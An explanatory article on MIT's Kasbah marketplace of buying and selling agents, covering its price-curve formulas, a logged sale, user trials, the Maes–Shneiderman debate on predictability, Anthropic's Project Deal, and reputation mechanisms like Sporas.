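# Pattie Maes's research on software agents that buy and sell, and the Kasbah marketplace

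## What was Kasbah, and how did its agents strike a deal?

Kasbah was an experimental online marketplace in which computer programs bought and sold goods on behalf of people. Anthony Chavez, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Pattie Maes, a professor at the MIT Media Lab, described it in 1996. Someone selling a bicycle would create a program, describe the bicycle, set acceptable prices, and leave the program to find and negotiate with buyers' programs. Maes's research group tested the system with guests at a symposium that October and opened a version to the MIT community in 1998.

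Maes's group, first called Autonomous Agents and later Software Agents, wanted to change how people used computers. A computer in the mid-1990s did roughly one thing for each click or menu choice. MIT News' *Software agents can smooth users' interactions with computers* reported in August 1995 that Maes expected people to delegate many of those tasks to programs, and it already listed an "e-shopper" among the possibilities. Maes had set out the idea a year earlier in *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload*. Elon University's database of early predictions about the internet quotes the article's main comparison, of an agent to a "personal assistant" that becomes competent by learning from its user.

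Guttman, Moukas and Maes (1998), in *Agent-mediated electronic commerce*, define software agents as programs to which a person can delegate all or part of a task, and which differ from ordinary software because they are personalised, run continuously and are semi-autonomous. A Kasbah agent met each of these conditions. It worked from one person's prices, kept trading after that person had logged off, and accepted or refused offers without supervision, though its owner could change its instructions or delete it at any time.

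In *Kasbah*, Chavez and Maes started from newspaper classifieds. Several newspapers had already put their ads online, and some sites let readers search them by keyword. With Stanford University's Infomaster, a user could fill in a form describing an apartment, and the system would search the ads of several local papers for it. These tools helped people find ads, but they still had to haggle themselves, and whoever placed an ad still had to wait for someone to notice it. Chavez and Maes wanted ads that would look for buyers, and want ads that would look for sellers. They thought many people would be glad to avoid talking to strangers. They also hoped that agents, being faster than people, might get better prices than their owners could.

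Unlike the agents Maes described in 1994, Kasbah's agents did not learn. Chavez and Maes wrote that the agents were "not tremendously smart" and used no artificial intelligence or machine learning, although the group was working on agents that did. Brandeis University's *Agents*, a set of lecture notes on Maes's 1994 article, lists four ways for an agent to become competent: by watching and imitating its user, from the user's feedback, from explicit instructions, and by asking other agents for advice. The notes add that this kind of learning requires a good deal of repetitive behaviour. The group's e-mail agent, Maxims, had plenty to learn from because it watched a person read, file and delete messages every day, whereas a student sells a bicycle only once. Chavez (1997) makes this comparison in *Kasbah*, a thesis with the same short title as the paper, and concludes that a one-time job calls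 for explicit instructions.

### What the owner decided

An agent's owner, the person who created it and for whom it traded, first described the item. For a selling agent, the owner then set a deadline, a desired price and a limit price. The agent opened at the desired price, the best the owner hoped for, and could accept nothing below the limit price. A buying agent opened low and rose towards the most it was allowed to pay. The owner also chose the price curve, which determined how the agent moved from one price to the other over time. Finally, the owner chose whether the agent needed approval before it closed a deal and whether it sent an e-mail when it reached one.

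Chavez and Maes give examples of how people might use these settings. A graduating student would set a deadline that fell before they left campus. Somebody clearing junk out of a basement might set a high desired price, in case a buyer would pay it, and a much more realistic limit. An owner who refused to haggle could set the two prices equal, which flattened the price curve and made the agent much like an ordinary ad.

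Within that range the agent had no discretion at all, because its price at any moment depended only on the clock. Smith (1998), in *Kasbah@MIT*, the thesis on the version that opened to the university, gives the asking price of a selling agent as:

P(t) = PD − k(PD − PF), where k = ((t − t0) / (tf − t0))^a

PD is the desired price, PF is the limit price, t0 is the agent's start time, tf is its deadline, and t is the current time. The fraction inside the brackets is therefore the share of the agent's time that has passed, and k increases from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline. A buying agent uses the formula P(t) = PD + k(PF − PD), so its price rises over time.

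The owner's choice of curve set the exponent a. With a = 1, which the group called the "anxious" strategy, the price moved in a straight line. With a = 2 ("cool-headed"), it moved slowly at first and faster later. With a = 3, which had several names, including "greedy", "frugal" and "patient", it hardly moved until near the end. If a seller wants 100 but would settle for 50, then halfway to the deadline the anxious agent asks 75, the cool-headed one 87.50 and the greedy one 93.75. With nine tenths of the time gone, they ask 55, 59.50 and about 64, and all three reach 50 at the deadline.

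Guttman and colleagues describe the slowest curve as exponential, but it is cubic in the 1996 paper and both theses. The theses are more reliable on this point because they include the formula. "Exponential" is probably a loose description of a curve that starts flat and ends steep.

### How the agents met and talked

When a new selling agent entered, the marketplace program sent it a list of the agents trying to buy that kind of item and told those agents about the new seller. It did the same for new buying agents. When an agent made a deal or shut down, the marketplace took it off the other agents' lists. Chavez and Maes compared this arrangement to a set of tents, with one for cars, say, and another for apartments in Cambridge.

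Matching was easy in the first prototype because the only goods were playing cards, which the system could describe exactly by suit and face value. Books and records were harder because owners typed in the titles and names themselves. The version in Smith's thesis compared two entries and treated them as a match if they were more than 66 percent alike, a threshold found by trial and error. This method could match a misspelled "George Orwell" to the correct name, but it could also mistake "physics" for "psychics", which is one reason agents in that version checked with their owners before buying.

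Once matched, the agents communicated through a very small set of messages. In the first prototype, an agent could ask another what item it was trading, what its current price was, and whether it would accept a particular offer. The reply to an offer was either "accepted" or "rejected". Every exchange was between two agents, and no agent could broadcast to the whole market or listen in on the others. *A Real-Life Experiment in Creating an Agent Marketplace*, by Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues, reports that by October 1996 the group had dropped the question about the item and an accepted offer had become binding on both agents.

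The agents seemed to bargain all at the same time, but in fact the program ran them one after another. In each cycle every agent got one turn, in random order. On its turn, an agent in the first prototype did the following:

1. It worked out its current price from the price curve.
2. It chose one agent to approach. It left out any agent it had already dealt with in the current round, and a round ended only when it had dealt with everyone on its list. Among the rest it preferred agents it had never contacted, and after that the one whose last known price was best.
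3. It made an offer at its own current price. If the other agent refused, it asked for that agent's price and stored the answer.

An agent accepted any offer at least as good as its own current price and refused the rest. An incoming offer also counted as contact for the round, so neither agent used a turn to repeat the exchange. Each agent kept a log of these exchanges, which its owner could use to adjust the prices.

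### The sale of an Ace of Spades

Chavez and Maes published the complete log of one sale. Agent 1 was selling an Ace of Spades, with a desired price of 100, a minimum of 50, and 226 seconds to sell it. Agent 2 was buying an ace of any suit and could raise its offer from 50 to 85 over the same time. Agent 3 was buying any spade and could raise its offer from 70 to 110 over 286 seconds. All three used the straight-line price curve, and each got a turn about every nineteen seconds.

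| Seconds since the start | Agent 1 asks | Agent 3 offers | Agent 2 offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 100 | 70 | 50 |
| 20–21 | 96 | 73 | 53 |
| 39–40 | 91 | 75 | 56 |
| 58–59 | 87 | 78 | 59 |
| 77–78 | 83 | 81 | 62 |
| 96 | 79 (Agent 3 accepts) | – | – |

By the time of the sale, Agent 1 had turned down ten offers and had five of its own refused. Yet its owner would have taken 50 for the card, and the owner of Agent 3, which was looking for a spade, would have paid 110, so the first offer of 70 was acceptable to both owners. Agent 1 refused it because its price curve was still at 100. Neither agent disclosed its limit, and they reached a deal because their prices changed over time, not by arguing as people do when they haggle.

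The log also includes an example of the rule about rounds. After 77 seconds Agent 3 offered 81, the best price so far, but Agent 1, which was asking 83, turned it down. Agent 1 then used its own turn to offer the card to Agent 2, whose last bid had been only 59, because Agent 2 was the only contact left in that round.

Nineteen seconds later Agent 1's price had dropped to 79. It offered the card to Agent 3 at that price, and Agent 3 accepted. By the formula, Agent 3's price had risen to about 83, so Agent 1 sold for roughly four points less than Agent 3 would have paid, and for less than the 81 Agent 1 had just refused. The two prices had crossed after about 83 seconds, at a little under 82, but neither agent had a turn until second 96. By then any price from 79 to 83 would have satisfied both agents. Each agent offers its own current price, so the card sold for 79 because Agent 1's turn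 came first. If Agent 3 had gone first in that cycle, it would have offered 83 and Agent 1 would have accepted.

By the same formula, if the owner had chosen the cubic curve, Agent 1's price would have met Agent 3's after about 136 seconds, at about 89. That would have been a better sale, provided no rival seller offered a spade in the extra 53 seconds. Without Agent 3 in the market, Agent 1 would have had to wait about 133 seconds for its line to meet Agent 2's, at roughly 71.

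### Asking first

People who tried the card-trading prototype noticed a closely related fault in which agents accepted an offer when a better one was available. Chavez attributed this to an oversight in the negotiation code and said that later versions corrected it. In the October 1996 version, an agent on its turn looked for the trader with the best current price and asked what that price was before making any offer. A selling agent then offered at the buyer's price if that was higher than its own, and at its own price otherwise. Under this rule, Agent 1 would have asked Agent 3 for its price at second 96, received an answer of about 83, and sold the card at that price.

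This was a clear improvement for the agent whose turn it was, but the two agents still did not split the difference between their prices. If Agent 3 had moved first, it would have asked Agent 1's price, which was 79, and bought at that price. In October the agent making the offer kept the whole difference, which it had given away in the first prototype. Which side benefited still depended on the order of turns. An agent receiving an offer also continued to accept any that met its current price, so a seller could take 79 from one buyer while another was willing to pay more.

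Asking an agent its price before making an offer works only if the answer is true. Chavez acknowledged that Kasbah's agents were built to rely on truthful answers from every other agent, which was safe while the group wrote all of them. If an agent had given its price as 60 and then refused 60, a Kasbah agent would have kept offering 60.

The group's own writings disagree about who could make an offer. In the Ace of Spades log both sides do, and Chavez and colleagues describe the October version the same way. Guttman and colleagues wrote in 1998 that a buying agent could only bid and a selling agent could only answer yes or no. The group may have simplified the rules for the later system. But in Smith's thesis, from the same year, buying agents agree to any price at or below their own, which would be an odd rule if sellers never proposed prices. The rules affect who benefits from a deal.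 If only buyers bid, and each bids its own current price, the seller always gets the difference between the two agents' prices.

### A continuous double auction

Chavez and colleagues likened the market as a whole to a continuous double auction, in which both buyers and sellers name prices. "Continuous" means that traders can come and go, and a sale can happen whenever a buyer's price reaches a seller's, without an auctioneer stopping the market to match everyone up. Stock exchanges work this way for much of the day, and the group saw newspaper classifieds as a slower example.

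The comparison fits Kasbah's basic condition for a sale, which is that the two price lines have met. It fits less well on information, because traders on an exchange can usually see the best prices on offer, while a Kasbah agent had to ask other agents for their prices one at a time, although in October the marketplace would point it to the best one. Chavez and colleagues also noted that buying agents that kept raising their bids behaved like bidders in an English auction, where the price climbs until one bidder is left. Selling agents that kept cutting their price, they noted, behaved like the seller in a Dutch auction, who lowers the price until somebody buys. But the agents behaved this way because of how the group had written them, and no market rule required an agent to change its price.

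Economists had studied continuous double auctions less than other kinds, so the group had no proven best strategy to borrow. Guttman and colleagues say that Kasbah's strategies imitated the haggling in classified ads and were not meant to be optimal. Smith calls the agents opportunistic because they take the first deal that meets their terms, and compares them to a person who advertises a car for $1,906 and sells it to the first caller with the money.

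A buyer could wait for a seller's price to fall, but Smith considered this unlikely because buyers did not know the seller's deadline, limit price or type of curve. That argument is reasonable for the agents the group had built, none of which looked for patterns, but weaker for a cleverer program. In the Ace of Spades sale, Agent 3 received prices of 100, 96, 91, 87 and 83 from Agent 1 at nearly equal intervals, and a program could easily have spotted the straight line and predicted the next price. Chavez expected that outsiders' agents might one day exploit simple agents like the group's, and even hoped they would, because an arms race between rival programs would push the technology forward.

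## What happened when people used Kasbah?

Maes's group tested Kasbah with people three times. The first trial, in early 1996, was a card game among colleagues. The second was a one-day market for conference guests that October. The third was a website, opened in 1998, where people at MIT could sell each other used books and CDs for real money. People traded briskly at the conference, where the group supplied the goods and money, but made few trades on the website, where they used their own.

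### A card game among colleagues

About ten students and one faculty member, all from Chavez's own research group, played the card game. Each player got a virtual hand of cards and a fixed sum of play money, and had two days to build the best poker hand. Players could not swap cards directly, so someone holding two kings, a three and a four had to create agents to sell the low cards, then use the proceeds to buy more kings. The winner got a gift certificate for a local coffee and ice cream shop. Chavez talked to the players throughout and interviewed them all afterwards, but the group published no figures on deals or prices.

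The players enjoyed themselves, and nearly all said they would hand over much of the work of trading cheap items to an agent. Chavez admitted that people who did research on agents were likely to say this. The players were less happy with the agents they had used. Chavez and Maes report that players were disappointed when an agent did something "dumb", such as passing over a better offer, even though most of them knew how the agents worked.

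They also disliked having to give such precise instructions. Chavez and Maes point out that someone selling a house would complain to the estate agent that the sale was taking too long, rather than ask for a switch from a cubic price curve to a linear one. Many players did not want to name a desired price and would have preferred the agent to work one out from what comparable cards were selling for. Chavez and Maes concluded that people needed smarter agents that could follow general directions.

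A year later, Chavez described the same test differently. When asked how to improve the agents, most players had requested more information so that they could set prices better themselves, and some had wanted finer control over the price curve. They had not asked for more complex behaviour, which somewhat surprised Chavez. The two accounts could both be true, since a player who doesn't know what a king is worth might want either a list of recent prices or an agent that could use one. But they suggest different designs, and interviews with eleven colleagues are not enough to choose between them. For the October trial, the group kept the agents simple and gave users much more market information.

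The game was also a poor imitation of a market. It never had more than about 30 active agents, so players could work out how to manipulate prices. Some watched their agents closely and kept adjusting them, which Chavez said almost defeated the purpose of having an agent.

### A market for one day

On 30 October 1996 the Media Lab held a symposium called "Digital Life" for 171 guests from industry. Many were not technical, and none had come across Kasbah before. Each guest received three objects and 50 "bits" of play money. The objects were cameras, watches, mugs, lunch pails, canvas bags, boxes of chocolates and three different books. Guests could trade through agents from 11 a.m. to 5 p.m. and keep whatever they ended up with. They could then spend any remaining money on wine, at 70 bits a bottle, which gave them some idea of what a bit was worth.

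To keep trade moving, the group set up 20 kiosks and showed current prices on large screens and a ticker. Guests logged in at the kiosks by scanning their name badges, and a typical visit took about five minutes. Every guest also carried a pager, on which they got announcements of deals and, from halfway through the day, advice. For example, if an agent's limit for a box of chocolates was 20 percent below the average selling price, its owner got a message suggesting a higher limit.

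Owners could not back out of a deal. They went to a staffed transaction centre to exchange the object for the money. If only one of them turned up, the staff completed the trade with that person from their own stock of goods and bits.

Chavez and colleagues counted 625 agents over the day, of which 510, or 82 percent, made deals. Each deal involved two agents, so there were about 255 trades, and the average guest took part in roughly three. Demand was uneven, with 145 agents trading cameras and only 14 trading lunch pails. The staff contributed to the overall success rate by adding their own agents shortly before the close to distribute the leftover goods, and the published totals do not separate these from the guests' agents.

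### Did the choice of strategy matter?

The group expected anxious agents, which moved fastest towards their limit price, to make more deals than frugal agents but on worse terms. This was true of mugs. Among agents trying to buy one, 90 percent of the anxious agents succeeded, paying about 45 bits on average, compared with 65 percent of the frugal agents, who paid about 25. For most other goods, however, the frugal agents had the highest success rate.

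Chavez and colleagues suspected that the owners were responsible. Guests changed or deleted agents 6.5 times each on average, or nearly twice per agent, since the average guest had between three and four. An owner who grew tired of watching a frugal agent's price barely move could reset it, and after that the agent's success was poor evidence of how well its original strategy worked.

The prediction about success rates was weak. All the price curves reached the limit price at 5 o'clock, so an anxious and a frugal buyer with the same starting and limit prices would have finished the day offering the same amount. The anxious buyer would have reached its limit sooner, but that helps only if the goods are running out. Comparing how long each agent took to make a deal would have been a better test, but the group had not recorded the data properly.

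The results on price were more consistent. Chavez and colleagues found that anxious buyers paid more for virtually every kind of good. Chavez adds that the difference was small for most of them, so the mugs were an extreme case. (One sentence in that thesis has the anxious agents paying less, but its conclusion, that frugal agents tended to get better deals, suggests that the two names were swapped by mistake.)

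Even a consistent difference between strategies does not show that the price curve caused it, because guests chose the strategies themselves. Somebody who picked "frugal" may also have set a low limit price, which leads to cheaper purchases regardless of the curve. To separate the two effects, the group would have needed to assign strategies at random to agents with the same prices and stop their owners from interfering. A few guests tried something similar by creating three agents with different strategies to sell the same kind of good, to see whether the agents behaved as described.

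It is unclear which strategies were popular because the accounts conflict. Chavez and colleagues write that most agents were anxious and very few were frugal or greedy. But according to Chavez, the frugal and greedy strategies were common and the cool-headed one was the least used.

### Free watches and worthless money

Moukas, Guttman and Maes (1998) recall in *Agent-mediated Electronic Commerce: An MIT Media Laboratory Perspective* that at about 12:30 a guest started a rumour that everyone would get a free watch at the end of the day. The price of watches plunged as people hurried to lower their buying agents' offers, then recovered when they learned that the rumour was false. The agents could not respond to news, so anyone who had used Kasbah as intended, by creating an agent and leaving it alone, would have kept bidding for a watch that others expected to get for free.

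Prices generally rose towards the end of the afternoon. Chavez and colleagues attributed this to the price of the wine. Guests with fewer than 70 bits could not buy a bottle, and their money was about to become worthless, so it made sense to spend it on anything available. The amount of money in the market supports this explanation. The guests started with 8,550 bits in total, enough for 122 bottles, so unless the transaction centre added a lot of money, at least 49 people would be unable to buy one.

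But the wine may not explain all of the increase in watch prices. Chavez describes the chart of these prices as showing the average price that buying agents were offering, and the group had programmed those agents to raise their offers as the deadline approached.

Some guests bought more than they could pay for. Each agent had its own limit price but no information about its owner's funds or other agents, so a guest with 50 bits could have three agents each bidding up to 40. A few guests had misunderstood how their agents would bargain. Others had counted on sales that did not happen, or assumed that they could get credit. The transaction centre bought the goods so that the sellers would not be upset. Chavez and colleagues had considered letting owners link their agents, so that once one bought something the others would stop, but they left this out because they thought it would take too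 long to explain.

Guests also traded with each other directly, without using agents. The group had expected this and had chosen not to forbid it. Chavez believed that most people still used Kasbah for their trades, but nobody counted the direct trades.

The group did not do a formal survey, but staff heard mostly favourable comments. Some guests skipped symposium sessions to follow their agents at the kiosks. That is good evidence that they enjoyed the game, but they were spending time on a system that was meant to save it.

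At the symposium, people with no preparation could set up a trading agent in a few minutes and understand roughly what it was doing. The event could not show whether they would trust an agent with their own money, because they had none at stake. It also revealed little about whether strangers would honour their agents' deals, since the staff made up for anyone who failed to appear. Buyers were unusually easy to find because the group had brought 171 people into one building, given them a small range of standard goods, and set the same deadline for every agent.

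### Books and CDs for real money

In their paper on the symposium, Chavez and colleagues announced a larger trial for early 1997, with up to 10,000 users trading books, music and Magic cards (collectable cards for a fantasy game). Kasbah@MIT opened on 3 February 1998, for books and music only. Anyone with a valid e-mail address could join. Smith hoped that students would use the site to sell their old textbooks, and the form for describing a book had a space for its MIT course number. Users were now trading their own goods and spending their own money, with no transaction centre to step in if one side of a deal did not turn up.

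In the three and a half months before Smith finished the thesis, 719 people joined and created many agents, very few of which traded. Smith found the low number of transactions "somewhat disturbing but equally informative" and called the results quantitatively inconclusive. The plan had been to collect measures such as how long deals took, how often owners changed their agents' settings, and how many agents reached their deadline without a deal. With so few trades, Smith reported only the numbers of agents and transactions.

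One cause was a thin market, with too few buyers and sellers for any particular item. At the symposium there were on average about 70 agents for each kind of good, and one Media Lab mug was as good as another. On Kasbah@MIT, every title was in effect a separate market. To sell an album, an agent needed someone else on the site to want that album, in that condition, at an acceptable price, before the deadline.

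Smith reproduces the home page of a user with 29 active agents, one of which was selling a used copy of Crowded House's *Woodface*. The agent was asking $4.09 and could go down to $4.00. With only nine cents left to concede, it needed a buyer much more than a better bargaining strategy.

Smith saw this as a problem of getting a market started. People trade where there are already plenty of things they want, and a new site does not have them yet. Kasbah's agents could save their owners the trouble of searching, but they could not find buyers who had never joined. Smith also pointed out that most items in online classifieds never sell. The comparison is fair, but it is a weak defence because Kasbah was supposed to improve on classified ads by actively looking for buyers.

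The other cause was the server, which slowed down as people created more agents. A single marketplace program still gave every agent one turn per cycle, so each new agent lengthened the wait for the rest. At one agent per second, an agent in a market of 100 waited more than a minute and a half between turns, and in a market of 500 it would have waited more than eight minutes. Running the agents faster made the website unresponsive, because the same program also fetched the information for users' pages. According to Smith, people waited longer and longer for a page to load, and then found that their agents had made very little progress. The group could not fix this with its equipment, so it adjusted the balance between running agents and serving web pages at the busiest times.

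The thin market probably did more damage than the slow server. With several hundred agents in the marketplace, two agents took several minutes to complete a deal. That is frustrating to watch, but it hardly matters to someone who has weeks to sell a textbook. The slow server didn't hold back an agent's price either, because the price changed with time even if the agent rarely got a turn. But the delays may have discouraged people from coming back, leaving even fewer buyers and sellers.

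Smith found the comments from users more encouraging. They praised the site's layout, and nobody complained that their agents had failed to make a deal. The main request was for a way to create agents in batches, since anyone selling many CDs had to fill in the forms for each one. Smith took the lack of complaints as a sign that people were content to have an agent working for them in case a match appeared. That may be true of some, but people who had lost interest would have had little reason to write in, and those whose CDs didn't sell had lost only the time they spent on the forms.

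### The systems that followed

By May 1998 the group had already begun to replace Kasbah@MIT. Smith expected the new system to handle any kind of goods, let agents negotiate over more than price, and divide the work among several linked marketplaces, which could run on different computers. Dividing the work dealt directly with the slow server. Handling any kind of goods might attract more traders, but it could also spread them more thinly across the market.

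Wang's MIT master's thesis, *Market Maker* (1999), presented Kasbah's successor as an "infrastructure" for marketplaces that used agents. The following year, *Design and Implementation of an Agent-Based Intermediary Infrastructure for Electronic Markets*, by Tewari and Maes, described MARI, which combined features of Market Maker and Tête-à-Tête, another of the group's projects. Tewari and Maes give no figures for how many people had used Market Maker or what those people had traded.

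MARI was intended mainly for services, with language translation as the first example, and it no longer had agents take turns. It matched all the active buyers and sellers at once, choosing the pairs that gave the largest total difference between what buyers would pay and what sellers would accept. By default it set each price halfway between those two amounts, so neither side gained from the order in which the program ran the agents. This method also needed enough buyers and sellers to match. In 2000 Tewari and Maes had a working prototype and were still planning to try it with users in an online youth community called Nation1.

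## Why should anyone trust an agent, or the stranger behind it?

Anyone who used Kasbah with real money had to trust their own agent to trade sensibly and the person behind the other agent to hand over the goods or pay. Maes's group came to believe that people's trust in their own agents limited how clever those agents could usefully be. The group also built a rating system to help traders judge each other.

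### Did people prefer simple agents?

After the October 1996 trial, Chavez and colleagues wrote that user acceptance probably limited trading agents more than the state of AI did. They had simplified Kasbah's agents because early user tests suggested that people were uneasy about handing a purchase to a program with complex, unpredictable behaviour. They thought people were especially uneasy when the agent could close a deal by itself.

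By 1998 the claim was stronger. Guttman and colleagues wrote that "preliminary experiments" with Kasbah showed consumers preferred simple agents with fixed strategies to "smarter" ones that kept adapting to the market.

The evidence for this is thin. The group's papers don't report how many people took part, what they compared, or how many preferred each agent. The papers also differ on where the finding came from. Chavez and colleagues attribute it to tests held before the symposium, while Moukas and colleagues, also writing in 1998, attribute it to interviews with participants.

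It is also unclear which adaptive agents anyone could have tried. Early in 1996 the group was still working on agents that used AI, and in its paper on the October trial it listed agents that would respond to the number of rival buyers and sellers as future work. People may have used an unpublished prototype or only heard such an agent described, in which case their reactions would be much weaker evidence.

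By contrast, the card players wanted smarter agents, at least according to the 1996 account. But they had little to lose by asking for them, since they were bargaining over playing cards with play money.

The two findings are compatible if people dislike unpredictable agents more than intelligent ones, which is plausible, though the group never tested it. When the group made its agents ask for a price before making an offer, the agents became more competent but no harder to predict. By contrast, when an agent cuts its price because three rival sellers have appeared, its owner sees the price drop and can't easily tell whether it was a shrewd move or a fault.

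Smith deliberately left complex strategies out of the 1998 version so that owners could predict exactly what their agents would do. But as Smith acknowledged, owners who wanted to account for rival sellers then had to watch the market and keep resetting their agents by hand, which was the kind of work agents were supposed to remove.

### The debate with Ben Shneiderman

Smith cited Ben Shneiderman on predictability. Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, had debated Maes the year before. In 1982 he coined the term "direct manipulation" for interfaces in which people point at what they want, see the result immediately and can easily undo it. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from their debates at two conferences.

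Shneiderman's main concern was responsibility. People can take responsibility for a result when they can see what the system is doing and predict what it will do next. He thought talk of intelligent, autonomous agents undermined this by encouraging people to blame the computer for failures that programmers or operators had caused.

Shneiderman also doubted, in a written statement for the second debate, that a computer could work out people's intentions or do much with vaguely stated goals (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997, *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation*).

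Shneiderman's alternative was a better display. One of his group's programs, FilmFinder, plotted 1,500 films by year and popularity, and users moved sliders to narrow the selection until few enough remained for their titles to appear. A similar display of 4,700 young offenders' records showed odd lines of dots, which turned out to be groups of people arrested together in drug raids. He argued that it would be hard to program an agent to anticipate every such pattern that a person could spot at a glance.

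Maes had no objection to good displays but did not think they were enough. The web was too disorderly and changed too fast to lay out on a screen, many of its users had no training, and people had more to keep track of than they could manage. People would also rather not do some jobs at all. Maes would not repair a car even if it had a perfect interface for fixing the engine, and was content to leave the details to a mechanic.

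Maes said that her group had concentrated on tasks where mistakes do little harm, because it would be very hard to build agents that were always right. In her example from Kasbah, an agent had two months to sell a U2 album, starting at $12 and going no lower than $9, so a badly timed sale would cost the owner at most $3. Starting with such tasks is sensible, but it leaves open whether people should let an agent buy them a car.

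By the end, Maes and Shneiderman agreed on much. Maes said that users must understand what an agent does and must never feel out of control, and Shneiderman replied that he could have written that slide himself. He also accepted adaptive software "below the table", such as a car engine that adjusts itself while the accelerator does what the driver expects.

Maes was less consistent about responsibility. Maes predicted in the written statement that people would stop taking responsibility for every move the computer made, but said in the debate that owners should take responsibility for their agents. Both can be true if an owner answers for the outcome without supervising each step. Shneiderman worried that people who cannot follow the steps are in a poor position to answer for the outcome.

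Maes had suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a sort of agent. Alan Wexelblat borrowed it to take pictures during the debate, and most came out blurred because the camera had focused on a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman blamed himself for not explaining the camera, Wexelblat for using it, and perhaps the manufacturer for a design that gave no warning.

Shneiderman ended by urging researchers to study real users doing real tasks. The published debate includes no experiment in which people did the same shopping with and without an agent.

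### Who approved the deal?

Kasbah's safeguards changed with each version. In the first prototype, owners could choose whether to approve a deal before their agent closed it. At the October symposium, every deal was binding and agents closed deals without asking first. Some guests' agents spent more than the guests had.

Chavez and colleagues suggested several remedies. An owner's agents could share a spending cap and keep their combined bids below it, although this would fail if the owner also spent money elsewhere. Agents could instead draw directly on the owner's bank or credit card account, but this would raise security questions and still require caps. The third idea was linked agents, which the group had left out of the symposium version.

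The guest with 50 bits has three agents, each allowed to bid up to 40. A shared cap would stop them from all bidding 40 at once, because their bids would add up to 120. Linking the agents would let all three bid 40 safely, because only one could buy, but this works only if the guest wants just one of the three things.

Kasbah@MIT, the 1998 version, required an agent to get its owner's permission before going ahead with a match. Smith's reasons were that titles could be mismatched and that two copies of the same book could be in different condition. When an agent found a possible match, it messaged its owner and waited. The owner had to log in to the website to reply, and somebody else could take the deal in the meantime. If the owner refused, the agent would never deal with that trader's agent again. An owner who said yes and then had second thoughts could only shut the agent down, which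 also ended its other negotiations.

Permission therefore mainly checked that the agent had found the right item, while the limit price capped what it could spend. An owner could approve the right book at an acceptable price and still not know whether a better agent would have paid less.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured that difference. For one week in December 2025, 69 employees of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, let Claude buy and sell their belongings. Each had $100 to spend. Claude first interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain.

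The agents then posted ads and haggled in ordinary English on Slack, a workplace messaging service. They had no price curve or fixed set of messages, and they never went back to their owners for approval. Anthropic added that it did not think agents should be deployed this way in the real world. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

Anthropic also ran three markets in parallel with the same people and belongings, but did not carry out the deals made in them. In two of the four markets, including the real one, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. Because chance decided who got the weaker agent, this was a better test than the comparison of strategies at the 1996 symposium, where guests chose their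 own.

People with Opus agents completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These are large differences when the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, and Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same person for $38. Anthropic cautions that the estimated price differences could be too high if Opus agents were also better at finding good opportunities.

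Owners rated the two models' deals almost equally, giving Opus's an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a seven-point scale where the midpoint, 4, meant fair. Anthropic also asked people to rank their results from the four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher.

Anthropic concluded that people with weaker agents did not notice their disadvantage. The ranking only weakly supports this, because it leans towards Opus, and 28 people are too few to distinguish a modest preference from chance. But these participants could compare all four results, whereas in an ordinary market the owner of the bicycle would have seen only the $38.

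Telling an agent to bargain hard made little difference either. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mainly because they had started with higher asking prices. Aggressive buyers did not pay less.

Anthropic's results count against the Kasbah group's claim that people will accept only agents whose behaviour they can predict, although Anthropic did not set out to test it. Participants gave full authority to trade to complex agents that sometimes behaved oddly. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. Even so, most participants said they would give agents that authority again, and 46 percent of those asked said they would pay for such a service.

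This is limited evidence about the public, though. The participants were volunteers who worked for the company that made the agents, and they were spending money it had given them on mostly cheap goods. Chavez had the same problem with the card players, who were agent researchers themselves.

More importantly, people's satisfaction with their agents was a poor guide to how well the agents performed. The Kasbah group treated user acceptance as the obstacle to better agents. But in Project Deal, people accepted their agents readily, and were about as satisfied with agents that got them worse prices as with those that got them better ones.

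### The Better Business Bureau

The traders in Project Deal were colleagues, but a buyer on Kasbah@MIT might know nothing about a seller except an e-mail address, and there was no transaction centre to turn to. The group's answer was the Better Business Bureau, named after the North American organisation that collects complaints about companies.

After a deal, each trader could rate the other from 0 to 5. Smith suggests they might consider, for example, whether the seller described the item accurately, whether the other person was prompt, and whether they tried to change the price when they met. New users started at 3, or "average". After that, a user's reputation was the plain average of all the ratings they received. Each owner set a minimum reputation, and their agent refused to deal with anyone below it.

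Smith admitted that nothing stopped a user with a poor rating from opening a new account. For example, an agent with a cutoff of 3 would refuse to deal with a trader whose four ratings averaged 1.5. To raise that average to 3, the trader would need three perfect ratings in a row from people with lower cutoffs. A new account started at 3 and required only another e-mail address. Anyone with an average below 3 could gain by opening one, so the cutoff worked best against people who hadn't thought of doing so.

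Smith pointed out that the plain average also combined a person's record as a buyer with their record as a seller. Someone who earned five ratings of 5 by paying promptly for cheap CDs, and five ratings of 1 by selling damaged ones, would have an average of 3. A long good record hid recent cheating. After 40 ratings of 5, a trader could receive ten zeros in a row and still have an average of 4.

Smith thought the system was good enough for used books and CDs, but warned that it could have "devastating results" with more valuable goods. eBay already partly addressed the problem of new accounts by telling users if the other trader had changed identity in the past 30 days, but this relied on the details people gave when they signed up.

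### Sporas and Histos

In *Collaborative Reputation Mechanisms in Electronic Marketplaces*, Zacharia, Moukas and Maes (1999) proposed two replacements. The first, Sporas, starts every new user at the bottom of the scale and never lets anyone fall below that point. A trader with a bad reputation therefore gains nothing by opening a new account.

After each rating, Sporas changes a trader's reputation R by:

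(1/θ) × Φ(R) × R_other × (W − R/D)

W is the new rating, from 0.1 for terrible to 1 for perfect, and D is the highest possible reputation. R/D is the rating expected from the trader's current reputation, and the formula uses only the difference between W and R/D. R_other is the reputation of the person giving the rating, so a well-regarded trader's opinion has more effect. The constant θ controls how quickly reputations change. The function Φ(R) = 1 − 1/(1 + e^(−(R − D)/σ)) makes changes smaller for people near the top of the scale, and σ sets how gradually this damping begins.

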